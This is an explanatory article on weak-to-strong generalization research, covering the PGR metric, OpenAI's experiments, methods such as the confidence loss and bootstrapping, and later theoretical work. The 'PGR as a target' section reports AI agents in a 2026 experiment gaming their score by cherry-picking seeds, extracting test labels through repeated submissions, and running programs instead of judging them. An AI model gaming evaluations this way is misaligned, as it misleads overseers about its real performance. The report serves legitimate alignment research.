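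Weak labels caused only a small part of this problem. On an unfamiliar dataset, Le and colleagues' naively finetuned students scored on average 6.37 points below a strong model trained on that dataset's correct labels. A strong model trained on the original dataset's correct labels would still have fallen 5.22 points short, so weak supervision accounted for the remaining 1.15. Testing on new data is still worthwhile because people would use a superhuman model on tasks unlike its training examples. But researchers should compare the student with a ceiling model on that new data before attributing a low score to weak supervision.

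### The need for correct labels

The experiment uses correct labels to train the supervisor, train the ceiling model, and grade all the models. Nobody would have these labels for a task that people can't evaluate. Burns and colleagues acknowledged this and said they used correct labels for scientific purposes. They also disclosed that they had checked students against correct labels many times while developing their methods, so it matters that they held back GPT-4 and many of the datasets during development.

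Researchers can use PGR to develop methods in advance, but it can't show whether a method has worked on a real superhuman model. Because their results varied so much between datasets, EleutherAI's team argued that even if a model happens to generalize in the desired way, people have to verify this with a signal more reliable than unaided human supervision.

Some theoretical work tries to predict the outcome without labels. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proposes a measure that compares the two models' internal representations and estimates how much of what the strong model can express is missing from the weak one. In three sets of experiments, each with one strong model and between 22 and 150 weak ones, the measure correlated strongly with how well the student performed. It could help someone choose among supervisors, but it's less useful for deciding whether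 to trust the resulting student, because a correlation across supervisors doesn't give any one student's error rate, and researchers needed correct labels to establish the correlation.

PGR does not compare the student with a large model trained directly on the correct labels used to train the supervisor. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) makes this comparison with an "outperforming ratio", which divides the error of a large model trained on those limited labels by the error of the student, after subtracting from both the error that no model could avoid. A ratio below 1 means that training the large model directly on the labels works better than using the weak supervisor. This matters to people who want to use the method to save on labeling today, but less for the analogy, in which the small model represents a human who has no correct labels to provide.

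### PGR as a target

In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran the strongest test of the metric so far, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They told nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to maximize it by improving weak-to-strong training. The researchers, who included Leike and Kirchner from the OpenAI paper, picked a supervisor and a student with a substantial performance gap between them. The agents devised training methods, ran them, and sent the student's predictions to a server, which held the correct labels and returned a PGR.

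Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on a dataset of preferences between chat replies and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after another five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

In some attempts, the agents exploited the scoring. They trained with many random seeds (the starting values for the random choices in training) and kept the result that happened to score highest. They also used the score to extract correct answers. If a test set has 1,000 examples and the gap is 20 points, one more correct prediction raises PGR by 0.005, so an agent could change a single prediction, submit again, and see from the score whether the new answer was right. The agents did this for the five examples they were least sure of. In a coding task, where the student was supposed to judge whether programs were correct, agents ran the programs instead.

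The researchers had not foreseen any of these tricks. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), they detected and disqualified the entries that used them. But Wen and colleagues conceded that unlimited submissions had in effect turned the test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose a method and so can't give an unbiased score for it. The 0.97 is probably too high, by an unknown amount.

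Results on other tasks are better evidence. The agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, after the researchers adjusted its settings but not the method itself. Another top method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding. When the researchers tried one of the successful ideas on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, accuracy rose by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspected they had not drawn out the larger model's own judgments well enough, because they had tried only one simple way of asking it which reply was better.

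## What OpenAI found, and the methods that narrowed the gap

Burns and colleagues first measured naive finetuning as a baseline, training the strong student on the weak labels with the ordinary loss and no added method. The student became more accurate than its supervisor in virtually every combination of task, supervisor and student, by a margin that depended heavily on the task.

### Language, chess and chat preferences

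The 22 language datasets gave the best results. The supervisors ranged from a model with about a ten-millionth of GPT-4's pretraining compute to one with a tenth of it. Even when a supervisor labeled data for a student many orders of magnitude larger, the median performance gap recovered (PGR) was above 20%, and for the largest students it was often above 50%. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student.

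The rise with student size is the more encouraging of these trends, because human supervisors will not get much smarter while the models do. A larger student usually has a higher ceiling, so even at a constant PGR it would gain more points over the same supervisor. On the language tasks, both the gap and the share of it that students recovered grew with student size.

The trend on chess puzzles was the opposite. With the smallest supervisors, PGR was close to zero, and making the student larger hardly changed its accuracy. PGR could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but for any given supervisor it fell as the student grew. The accuracy curves flattened, and the team thought they might show inverse scaling, where larger models do worse. In some cases, finetuning on labels from a much weaker supervisor made the student worse than the same base model without any finetuning.

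The paper does not explain why chess is different, but the labels may be part of the reason. On a yes-or-no question, even a poor supervisor's label is right more than half the time and includes a confidence level. In chess, a poor supervisor's label is a single move, usually a wrong one, so it contains little information about the intended task.

Results were worst on the ChatGPT preference data. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student. Accuracies on this task ranged from roughly 60% to 72%, so the gap was at most about 12 points, and a student that recovered 10% of it beat its supervisor by only about one point.

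### Two figures for GPT-4 with a very weak supervisor

The paper gives two different figures for how much of the gap naive finetuning recovers on the language tasks when the supervisor is much weaker than the student. According to the introduction, GPT-4 typically recovers "about half" of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervises it. The section on the confidence loss gives a median PGR of about 25% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student without that loss. If the supervisor scored 60% and the ceiling were 90%, the student would score 75% with a PGR of 50%, but 67.5% with a PGR of 25%.

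Both figures could be right if the GPT-2-level supervisor is larger than the smallest one, since PGR rises with the size of the supervisor. The paper doesn't specify how much compute "GPT-2-level" stands for. But the introduction reports that the confidence loss raises PGR to nearly 80% with the GPT-2-level supervisor, and the later section reports the same result for the smallest supervisor. That suggests the two supervisors are the same model, in which case "about half" is too high. An appendix puts the average PGR without the confidence loss at around 20%, which also fits the lower figure better.

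Burns and colleagues repeat both numbers without reconciling them in the version they published at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2024. The 25% is safer to quote for the widest gap because they specify which pair of models it describes. It also makes the remedy look more impressive, since the rise to 80% is then 55 percentage points instead of 30.

### Bootstrapping through intermediate models

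The chess results suggested that several small steps might work better than one big one, because PGR was high across small gaps and low across large ones. Alignment researchers had long discussed a similar plan for superhuman AI, called bootstrapping, in which people align a model slightly smarter than themselves, use it to align a smarter one, and continue from there.

In the experiment, only the original weak supervisor trained on correct moves. It labeled puzzles for a somewhat larger model, which trained on those labels and then labeled new puzzles for a still larger model. That model did the same for the final student. Each chain had two intermediate models and three rounds of training, with 50,000 new puzzles per round.

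An example with invented numbers shows why this can help. Suppose the supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles, and three larger models would solve 40%, 60% and 80% if they trained on correct moves. If the largest trains directly on the supervisor's labels with a PGR of 5%, it reaches 23%. Now suppose that every small step has a PGR of 40%:

- The first intermediate model reaches 20 + 0.4 × (40 − 20) = 28%.
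- The second, trained on the first one's labels, reaches 28 + 0.4 × (60 − 28) = 40.8%.
- The final student reaches 40.8 + 0.4 × (80 − 40.8) ≈ 56.5%.

The final student has recovered 61% of the original gap, although no single step recovered more than 40%. This assumes that later steps go as well as the first, which may be optimistic because each model can pass its errors on to the next. In the ICML version, the team suggested studying whether long chains lead to "model collapse", the degradation that can occur when models train on the output of other models.

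On chess, bootstrapping raised PGR, especially for the larger students. Accuracy kept rising with student size, whereas the naive students' accuracy had leveled off. In preliminary tests, bootstrapping brought only small improvements on the language datasets and none on the preference data. The team's explanation was that naive PGR on those tasks stayed roughly constant or rose as the gap widened, so splitting a wide gap into narrow ones would help little.

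Bootstrapping helps when a supervisor can teach a slightly stronger student fairly well but a much stronger one badly. With the ChatGPT preferences, supervisors taught even slightly stronger students badly, so chaining those steps together could not work well. The team concluded in 2023 that naive bootstrapping alone would not be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors.

### The auxiliary confidence loss

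Under naive finetuning, a student that correctly answers a question the supervisor got wrong has a high loss, so training pushes it toward the supervisor's mistake. To counter this on the language tasks, the team added an auxiliary confidence loss, a second term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they differ from the supervisor's labels.

Let $w$ be the weak label, the probability that the supervisor gave to "yes", and let $p$ be the student's own probability. The ordinary loss is the cross-entropy

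$$\text{CE}(p, w) = -w \log p - (1 - w)\log(1 - p),$$

which is lowest when $p = w$. The new method also converts $p$ into a definite yes or no, $\hat{p}$, which is either 1 or 0. The paper calls this the hardened prediction. The total loss is

$$L = (1 - \alpha)\,\text{CE}(p, w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(p, \hat{p}),$$

where $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Since the cross-entropy is linear in its target, the two terms combine into one:

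$$L = \text{CE}\big(p,\; (1 - \alpha)\,w + \alpha\,\hat{p}\big).$$

So the method amounts to replacing the weak label with a mixture of the weak label and the student's own hardened prediction.

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, while the student's hardened prediction is "no", or 0. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the new target is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.175. The new loss therefore pulls the student toward a fairly confident "no", whereas the ordinary loss would have pulled it toward a fairly confident "yes". If the student had agreed with the supervisor, the target would have been 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.925, more confident than the supervisor was.

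The weight doesn't start at 0.75. It begins at zero and rises in a straight line over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. For one of the largest students and a weak label of 0.7, the target changes as follows:

| Share of training completed | α | Target if the student's prediction is "no" | Target if it is "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
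| 5% | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| 20% and later | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.93 |

The gradual start matters because a model that has only just begun finetuning may not yet be answering the intended question, and the added term would reinforce whatever it happened to predict. The supervisor's labels dominate for the first few percent of training, but by the end of the warm-up they can no longer outweigh the student's predictions. Even if the supervisor were completely certain of "yes", a student that predicts "no" would get a target of 0.25 for "yes". After the warm-up, the weak labels can make the student less sure of an answer and affect which examples it considers more likely than others, but they can't move the target across 50%.

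To turn the student's probabilities into a yes or no, the team set a separate cutoff for each batch so that exactly half of its examples count as "yes". A batch is the group of examples that the model processes before each update. With a fixed cutoff of 0.5, the student could satisfy the added term by answering "yes" to everything. In the batches of 32 used for the language tasks, the 16 examples with the highest probabilities become 1 and the other 16 become 0. An example to which the student gives 0.6 may therefore count as a "no" if most of the probabilities in the batch are high.

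This rule gives the student information that the weak labels don't contain, namely that half of the correct answers are "yes". The team knew this because it had balanced the datasets. Someone screening code for security holes would not know in advance what share of it is unsafe. For unbalanced data, the paper recommends estimating the share from the weak supervisor's predictions, but a supervisor that misses most security holes would then distort the cutoff too. According to the paper, the rule made little difference for most datasets and pairs of models but a significant difference for a few. It is practical only when there are few possible answers, which rules out open-ended tasks such as writing chess moves.

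With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets, the student recovered almost the entire gap even with the smallest supervisors.

Burns and colleagues wrote on the paper's web page that the resulting model typically performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. They described it slightly more favorably in the abstract, as having "close to GPT-3.5-level performance". Both descriptions refer to accuracy on yes-or-no questions from standard datasets, so they don't mean that a GPT-2-level supervisor produced anything like the chat assistant OpenAI built on GPT-3.5.

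The loss did slightly worse than naive finetuning when the student was small. It also helped little, or hurt performance, when the supervisor and student were close in size, and on datasets where larger models did worse even with correct labels. These failures make sense because the loss reinforces the student's predictions whether or not they are right, so it should help only if the student is right more often than the supervisor when they disagree. This is probably true when the student is much more capable than its supervisor, but may not be when it is barely more capable.

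OpenAI acknowledges on the web page that the method did not work on the ChatGPT preference data. One possible reason is that a base model is bad at judging which chat reply people prefer, in which case making it more confident in its judgment would not help.

The paper traces the idea of rewarding confidence to a 2004 method for learning from partly labeled data. The idea also resembles self-training, in which a model trains on its own predictions. The team's contribution was to show how much rewarding confidence can help when the supervisor is far weaker than the student. When EleutherAI later tested open models, a variant of the confidence loss was the only change it tried that showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

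### Generative finetuning on chat data

For the preference task, the team tried to improve the student before it saw any weak labels. A base model is trained mostly on web pages, so it may not clearly represent which of two assistant replies a labeler would prefer. If so, that distinction will be hard to elicit with labels of any quality. Earlier work at OpenAI had shown that a language model trained to continue online reviews learns to represent clearly whether a review is positive or negative, without being given that label. The team hoped that training on chat data would similarly lead the student to represent the quality of replies clearly.

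The extra step, called generative finetuning, trains the student to predict the next token in the conversations and replies, without the labelers' choices. The researchers included the replies that labelers had ranked worst, so the text alone should not have taught the student which kind of reply to favor.

The paper reports that generative finetuning improved PGR by "approximately 10-20%", measured against a ceiling model that had the same extra training. These must be percentage points, because a relative gain of 20% would raise a PGR of 10% to only 12%. The paper reports a PGR of 30% to 40% when generative finetuning is combined with perfectly timed stopping, which typically adds only about five points. Stopping early helps because the student otherwise begins to overfit to the supervisor's errors, but choosing the best moment requires correct labels, so the team presented the combined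 figure only as an indication of what might be possible. PGR also improved when the supervisor received the extra training.

The experiment has two weaknesses. Some of the replies may have come from people or models stronger than the student, so the student could have learned something from them that a weak supervisor could not have supplied. The team acknowledged this and suggested collecting replies only from weaker models. The charts also stop at students with about a hundredth of GPT-4's compute, so they don't show whether the gain holds for GPT-4 itself.

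Even with this gain, the student recovered only about 20% to 30% of the gap on the one task taken directly from training a chat assistant. The team believed generative finetuning could also help on other tasks, but left this for future work.

### Methods that did not help

An appendix lists other methods that the researchers tried in preliminary experiments, several of which showed some promise. The researchers did not tune these methods carefully and noted that some might work with more effort.

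One method was to discard the labels in which the supervisor had the least confidence. The supervisor's probabilities should have been a good guide to which labels to keep, because they were usually well calibrated: answers given a 70% probability were correct about 70% of the time. The team kept the most confident 5% to 20% of the examples in each class. This helped when only about 60% of the weak labels were correct, but stopped being useful once 70% to 80% of them were. The method also has drawbacks, since it discards at least 80% of the data and the remaining examples are likely to be those that are easy for a small model.

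The team also tried simpler losses that reward confidence by pushing the student's probability away from 0.5. These helped when the researchers trained only a linear probe, but generally did worse than the main confidence loss when they finetuned the whole model. The team used linear probes to test ideas quickly, and had first seen the benefits of the confidence loss and bootstrapping there, but this case shows that probe results don't always carry over fully to finetuning.

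Another variant multiplies the two models' probabilities to get the target. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and the student gives it 0.2, the products are 0.14 for "yes" and 0.24 for "no". Rescaled to sum to 1, they give a target of 0.37 for "yes", a milder correction than the main method's. The variant beat naive finetuning on two language tasks but did worse than the main confidence loss. Because it doesn't depend on the rest of the batch, the team thought it might be adapted to open-ended tasks.

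The remaining methods brought no significant improvement over naive finetuning:

| Method | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Linear probe first | Trains a simple classifier on the unchanged model, then finetunes all layers, to protect what the model learned in pretraining |
| Stronger weight decay and dropout | Penalizes large parameters, or switches off random parts of the network during training |
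| LoRA | Restricts finetuning to a small, simple kind of change in each layer |
| Rephrasing | Has the student reword each question and penalizes it for answering the two versions differently |
| Noise-robust loss | Replaces the ordinary loss with one designed for data that contains wrong labels |
| Random label noise | Adds random errors to the weak labels |
| Weight averaging | Uses a running average of the parameters over the course of training |

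Most of these methods limit how closely a model can fit its labels or how far it can move from its starting point. The paper suggests this may not have helped because the strong students were already bad at reproducing the weak labels. The methods might help more with a student that can easily predict its supervisor's errors, as a superhuman model may be able to do with people.

In the experiment with random noise, the students reproduced the weak labels less accurately, especially early in training, but they were no better at the task. This is further evidence that preventing imitation is not enough by itself, and that the student also needs something better than the weak labels to rely on.

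### Will human feedback scale poorly?

One of the two conclusions Burns and colleagues drew from these results was that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), without further work, will probably scale poorly to superhuman models. The main findings in the 2023 paper say that naive RLHF "will likely scale poorly", but the abstract says "may" and the web page says "could". The ICML version uses "may" throughout.

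The preference task is the best evidence for this conclusion because it uses the kind of data on which OpenAI trained ChatGPT's reward models. If the people supervising a superhuman model are in the same position as the small supervisors, a reward model trained on their choices would judge replies only slightly better than they do. Even if PGR stayed constant, the shortfall would grow as the student's ceiling rose. Suppose a supervisor scores 62% and the student recovers 10% of the gap. The student falls 3.6 points short of a 66% ceiling, but 7.2 points short of a 70% ceiling.

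But the experiment covers only the reward model. A chat model trained against it might have learned to exploit its mistakes, making matters worse, or the training might have shown that a somewhat inaccurate reward model is good enough. In the ICML version, the team said this question was worth studying directly.

The 10% figure also comes from a harsher test than RLHF as developers practice it. As the paper notes, developers normally build a reward model from a model already trained on examples of good answers, not from a base model. Generative finetuning, the closest equivalent in the experiment, raised PGR to perhaps 20% or 30%. This is still low, but it is two or three times the figure that the pessimistic conclusion is based on.

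The team also did not know why preferences were so much harder than the language tasks, and it listed this as a question for future research. If the cause is peculiar to chat preferences, for example that labelers often disagree, the result is little evidence of whether people could supervise judgments with clearer answers, such as whether code contains a backdoor. The numbers support "may scale poorly", but they are too few and too poorly understood to support "will likely".

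### Is improvement tractable?

The other conclusion was that researchers can substantially improve weak-to-strong generalization, and with simple methods. The evidence for this is uneven, because each of the three remedies has a different task on which it worked:

| Remedy | Language datasets | Chess puzzles | ChatGPT preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence loss | Median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% at the widest gap | No result | Did not work |
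| Bootstrapping | Small improvement | Large improvement, mainly for larger students | No improvement |
| Generative finetuning | No result | No result | About 10 to 20 points more PGR |

The evidence is strongest for the confidence loss, which improved results on most of the 22 datasets. The team developed it without using GPT-4 or most of those datasets. The evidence for each of the other two remedies comes from a single dataset. The paper's main chart of improvements shows the best method for each task, so its three bars come from three different methods.

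That is reasonable for a proof of concept, which is all the paper claimed, but it would be a problem in practice. The researchers could tell which remedy suited which task because they had the correct answers. A supervisor without them would have to choose some other way, and the wrong choice can leave the student worse off than naive finetuning would. The chess results offer some guidance, since bootstrapping seems to help where PGR falls as the gap widens, but measuring PGR also requires correct answers.

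Later work supports the claim that improvement is possible and confirms that preferences are a difficult case. In Anthropic's 2026 experiment, published methods tuned by hand recovered only 23% of the gap on chat preferences, and Claude agents then closed nearly all of it. But one of the agents' ideas made no measurable difference to a production model, so the gap has proved easier to close on a benchmark than in practice.

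## Why a student can do better than its teacher

Naive finetuning rewards a student only for matching its supervisor's labels. A student that matched them on every possible example would have the supervisor's accuracy and a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0. Burns and colleagues noted that a student with unlimited training data should in theory match its supervisor this closely. Their students nearly always beat their supervisors, so they must have copied them imperfectly.

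But imperfect copying alone doesn't explain the gain. Suppose a supervisor answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a student copies 90 of its answers and reverses the other 10, chosen at random. On average, the student spoils seven right answers and fixes three wrong ones, so its score drops to 66. To outperform its supervisor, a student has to disagree with it mainly where it is wrong, even though the labels don't show which answers are wrong.

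### How much the student copies

The OpenAI team measured student-supervisor agreement, the share of test questions on which both models give the same answer. Agreement higher than the supervisor's accuracy is a sign that the student is copying the supervisor's errors. If a supervisor is right on 70 of 100 questions and the student agrees with it on 80, the student must have copied at least 10 errors, because the two can share at most 70 correct answers.

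With naive finetuning, the students' agreement with their supervisor was consistently high on all three kinds of task, and often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy, so the students were copying some of its errors. But larger students agreed with the supervisor less than smaller ones did, especially on questions it had got wrong.

It is surprising that a student can do better than its teacher, because a larger model can represent more complicated functions and should be better able to copy its supervisor, including its mistakes. The team suggested that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited finetuning data. Similarly, earlier research on training one model to match another found that students often fail to match their teachers even when they have the capacity to.

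The auxiliary confidence loss further reduced students' agreement with their teachers, mainly because the students copied fewer of the teachers' errors. In a few of the cases where it worked best, students predicted the correct answers more often than the labels they had trained on.

### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Ordinary overfitting occurs when a model memorizes examples it sees repeatedly. The team found that students could also overfit during their first pass through the training data, before they had seen any example twice. On the ChatGPT preference data, students much larger than their supervisors often improved at first and then lost accuracy well before the end of that pass. When the two models were closer in size, accuracy typically kept rising.

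Performance on test questions starts to drop too early for memorization of individual examples to be the cause. More likely, the student first learns the intended task and later learns the supervisor's systematic errors.

If so, the student is at its best partway through training. The team used correct labels to find that point, and stopping there added 15 points of PGR on the language tasks and about 5 on the preference data. Performance fluctuates during training, so the best point is partly luck and the true benefit may be slightly smaller.

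Without correct labels, people could stop training when the student best matches the weak labels on held-out examples, but on the language tasks this left PGR 10 points below what stopping by the correct labels achieved. For the widest gaps between models, the difference was 15 points with naive finetuning and about 5 with the confidence loss. This fits the idea that the confidence loss works partly by preventing the student from learning its supervisor's errors late in training.

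### Which errors the student learns

Some errors are much easier to learn than others. To see how much this matters, Burns and colleagues ran the questions in SciQ, a science dataset, through a single language model and recorded its activations for each question. The supervisor was a linear probe that could read only the first part of the list of activations. The student was a probe that could read more of the list, so it could copy the supervisor perfectly by ignoring the extra activations.

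The supervisors trained on 10,000 questions with correct answers and labeled another 13,000. Their students were barely more accurate than they were. The students agreed with the supervisors much more often than the supervisors were right, which shows that the students had learned the errors too.

The team then replaced each supervisor's labels with correct ones and flipped enough of them at random to bring the accuracy back down to the supervisor's. This time the students became substantially more accurate than their labels. Random errors average out because no feature of a question predicts them. For example, if 70% of the labels on a large group of similar questions are "yes" and the other 30% are random errors, a student that fits them as well as it can will give "yes" a probability of 0.7 on every question in the group. The errors make it less confident, but it still answers "yes".

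A third version combined the two kinds of error. The team added random noise to the labels from a probe that had access to only 300 numbers. A student with access to the full list was about as accurate as the probe's original labels. It had removed the noise but kept the probe's own mistakes.

The team also tested this on ordinary language datasets. It compared a real weak supervisor's labels with five artificial sets of the same accuracy, in which it had flipped correct labels either at random or by a rule such as text length. PGR varied widely between the sets despite their equal accuracy.

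The kind of error also affected the course of training. With a real weak supervisor, students often improved at first and then began to copy its mistakes. They began copying much sooner when the errors fell on the longest texts, presumably because length is easy to detect. With random errors, accuracy often improved throughout training. In an extreme test, the team wrote the supervisor's answer into each question, and the students' gain over the supervisor almost disappeared.

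So how well a superhuman student generalizes from human labels would depend on the kind of mistakes people make as well as the number. If the mistakes follow a simple rule, such as trusting any code with thorough comments, the student may learn the rule, but if the same number of mistakes come from fatigue or carelessness, more data may solve the problem.

### What weak labels change inside the student

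This explains why a student might not learn its teacher's errors, but not where its better answers come from. Under the elicitation argument, they come from pretraining, and the labels only indicate which of the model's concepts to use. If so, training on weak labels should make the correct concept easier to find inside the model.

Burns and colleagues tested this on a subset of the language tasks with linear probes that read the model's final activations. A probe can succeed only if a weighted sum of the activations separates right answers from wrong ones. Of the five training strategies they compared, three bear on this question:

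| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on the unchanged base model, with correct labels | 72% |
| Finetuning on weak labels, then a probe with correct labels | 78% |
| Finetuning on correct labels | 82% |

Finetuning on weak labels raised the probe's accuracy by 6 points, closing 60% of the 10-point gap between the first and last rows. Finetuning used only the supervisor's labels, including its mistakes, yet it made the correct answers easier to read from the activations. The finetuned student's own answers were noticeably less accurate than the probe's, so the student represented the task better than its output showed.

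The final probe needed correct labels, so the 78% is not a result of weak supervision alone. To avoid this, the team suggested first finetuning on weak labels to make the concept more linear, then looking for it with simpler probe-based methods that don't require correct answers.

A prompting experiment on seven of the tasks supports the same explanation. The researchers put five examples with the supervisor's labels into the student's prompt instead of finetuning it. This worked poorly for small students, but for the largest it matched or beat naive finetuning. Finetuning with the confidence loss was generally better than prompting. Five examples with unreliable labels can't teach a model much about science or ethics, but they can indicate what kind of answer is wanted, which was apparently most of what the largest students needed.

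### When disagreement guarantees a gain

These experiments show that students can filter out errors, and in 2024 several groups tried to prove conditions under which they must. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, the student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree.

Their theorem is about regression, in which a model predicts a number, such as how soluble a molecule is. Let $d(f, g)$ be the average squared difference between the predictions of two models $f$ and $g$. If $f_w$ is the weak supervisor, $f_{sw}$ the student trained on its labels, and $f^*$ the correct function, then

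$$d(f_{sw}, f^*) \le d(f_w, f^*) - d(f_{sw}, f_w).$$

The left side is the student's error, and the right side is the supervisor's error minus the misfit, which is the paper's term for the disagreement between supervisor and student. If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15.

The theorem assumes that the student can express the correct function, and that training finds the function closest to the supervisor's among those the student can express. It also assumes that the set of these functions is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. The set is convex if finetuning changes only the last linear layer of a network, but generally not if finetuning changes the whole network, as in most of OpenAI's experiments.

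In the proof, each possible function is a point, and $d$ is the squared distance between points. The functions the student can express form a convex region that contains the correct function, while the supervisor may lie outside it. Training moves the student to the point in this region that is closest to the supervisor.

The supervisor, the student and the correct function form a triangle. The angle at the student is at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, moving the student slightly toward the correct function would bring it closer to the supervisor. Because the region is convex, the new point would still be inside it, so the student would not have been the nearest point. When the angle at the student is at least 90 degrees, the squared length of the opposite side is at least the sum of the other two squares. The supervisor's error of 0.20 is therefore at least the student's error plus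 the disagreement of 0.05.

If the student can express every linear function of its representation, the angle is 90 degrees and the gain equals the disagreement. If it can also express the supervisor's function exactly, the nearest point is the supervisor itself, so the disagreement and the gain are both zero. This is close to what happened in OpenAI's SciQ experiment when the student could reproduce the supervisor's probe.

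Disagreement alone doesn't show whether the student or its supervisor is right. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models, so that the better one supervised the worse one, the disagreement matched the accuracy that the student lost. The theorem avoids this ambiguity by assuming that the student can express the correct function.

A second theorem relaxes the assumptions. If the best function available to the student has an error of $\varepsilon$, the bound loosens by a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. For $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ is 0.1, which is twice the guaranteed gain in the example even before multiplying by the constant. A limited number of labels adds further terms that shrink with the fourth root of that number, so halving these terms takes 16 times as many labels. The student may still outperform its teacher in such cases, but the theorem no longer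 guarantees it.

In experiments on artificial data, with 100 randomly generated tasks, the gain was almost exactly equal to the disagreement. The group found a similar pattern when small transformers supervised a larger one in predicting molecular properties, and also ran tests on natural language datasets. On one of the molecular datasets, they used the theorem to choose among eight supervisors. They picked the one with the lowest error after subtracting the disagreement, and it produced the best student. But that student's error was 1.07, above the simple formula's maximum of 0.90, so the extra terms matter in practice. The method also requires the supervisor's true error, which nobody can calculate without correct answers.

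Most of OpenAI's tasks were classification, which the theorem does not cover. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the rule to a broad family of error measures that includes the cross-entropy used to train classifiers. For classification, the paper also weakened the assumption that the student's functions form a convex set. It analyzed a student that is a weighted average of $k$ strong models and showed that the rule holds up to an error term that shrinks to zero as $k$ grows. This brings the theory closer to neural networks, but a single finetuned model is the case $k = 1$, where the error term is largest.

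### Learning from similar examples

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, attributed the gain to how examples relate to one another. They distinguished pseudo-label correction, in which the student correctly labels examples that its teacher got wrong, from coverage expansion, in which the student does well on examples that the teacher did not label.

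The running example is a teacher that judges film reviews by two words. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise gives no label. It gives the wrong label to a review that complains about the horrible traffic on the way to a wonderful film, but the right label to a paraphrase that calls the traffic awful and the film incredible.

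A student that responds to meaning gives both versions the same answer, so it has to contradict one of the two labels. If most paraphrases of mislabeled reviews have correct labels, copying the teacher's mistake means contradicting many correct labels. The student has a lower loss if it answers "positive" throughout and contradicts only the few incorrect labels, and in doing so it corrects the teacher.

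For a student to do better than its teacher, the theory requires two properties. The student must be robust, meaning it usually gives an example and its neighbors the same answer. Researchers can define neighbors as they like, for instance as fluent paraphrases. The data must also have expansion, meaning large groups of correctly labeled examples have many mislabeled neighbors. If a group makes up 40% of the correctly labeled examples and its neighbors make up 32% of the mislabeled ones, the ratio is 0.8. Expansion is measured by the number $c$, a lower limit on this ratio across all the groups that matter.

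Let $\alpha$ be the teacher's error rate for one class, such as positive reviews, and $\delta$ the share of labels in that class that the student contradicts. For a perfectly robust student, the theorem says that

$$\text{student's error} \le \delta + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right).$$

If the teacher is wrong on 20% of the examples, the student contradicts 15% of the labels, and $c$ is 0.8, the student's error is at most 0.15 + 0.20 × (1 − 1.2) = 0.11, or 11%. Without expansion, $c$ would be 0 and the limit would be 35%, so the student could be much worse than its teacher. The limit is looser for a student that isn't perfectly robust. Earlier theories of this kind required students to resist almost every misleading variation of an input, but Lang and colleagues proved a version for students whose answer on most examples matches their answer on most neighboring examples.

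Similar reasoning explains coverage expansion. In the simplest case, the teacher is wrong on 20% of the labeled neighbors of any group of unlabeled reviews. Suppose a robust student misjudges a share $e$ of the unlabeled reviews. It will make the same mistakes on their labeled neighbors and so contradict the labels on a share 0.8$e$ + 0.2(1 − $e$), or 0.2 + 0.6$e$, of them. If it contradicts 26% of the labels, $e$ must be 10%. The student's fit to the labels therefore limits its error on reviews the teacher never labeled. The Superalignment team wanted this kind of generalization for cases that no human looks at.

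The group tested the theory on film reviews with the two-word teacher. The student was a linear classifier that read the output of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that converts sentences into lists of numbers. The table shows the highest student error in five training runs, next to the limit predicted by a slightly tighter version of each theorem:

| Reviews | Teacher's error | Predicted limit on student's error | Student's measured error |
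|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, labeled | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive, labeled | 33% | 37% | 35% |
| Negative, no label | – | 37% | 16% |
| Positive, no label | – | 33% | 29% |

The second row is as informative as the first. It shows no improvement on positive reviews, where the theory did not guarantee one, and so contradicts any theory that predicts gains everywhere.

Still, this is one small test. Finding the group of examples with the lowest expansion is computationally intractable, so the researchers estimated it with a heuristic, and they needed correct labels to know which examples the teacher had got wrong. Under the theory, supervision would fail if people misjudged an example and everything similar to it, because the student would have no correctly labeled neighbors to learn from. This could happen if, for example, none of the reviewers could recognize a certain type of security hole.

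### Examples that show both an easy and a hard sign

Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) built on this theory in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* to ask which training data produce a gain. They assumed that some examples contain an easy pattern that both models can use, some contain a hard pattern that only the strong model can use, and some contain both. They defined the overlap density as the share of examples that contain both patterns.

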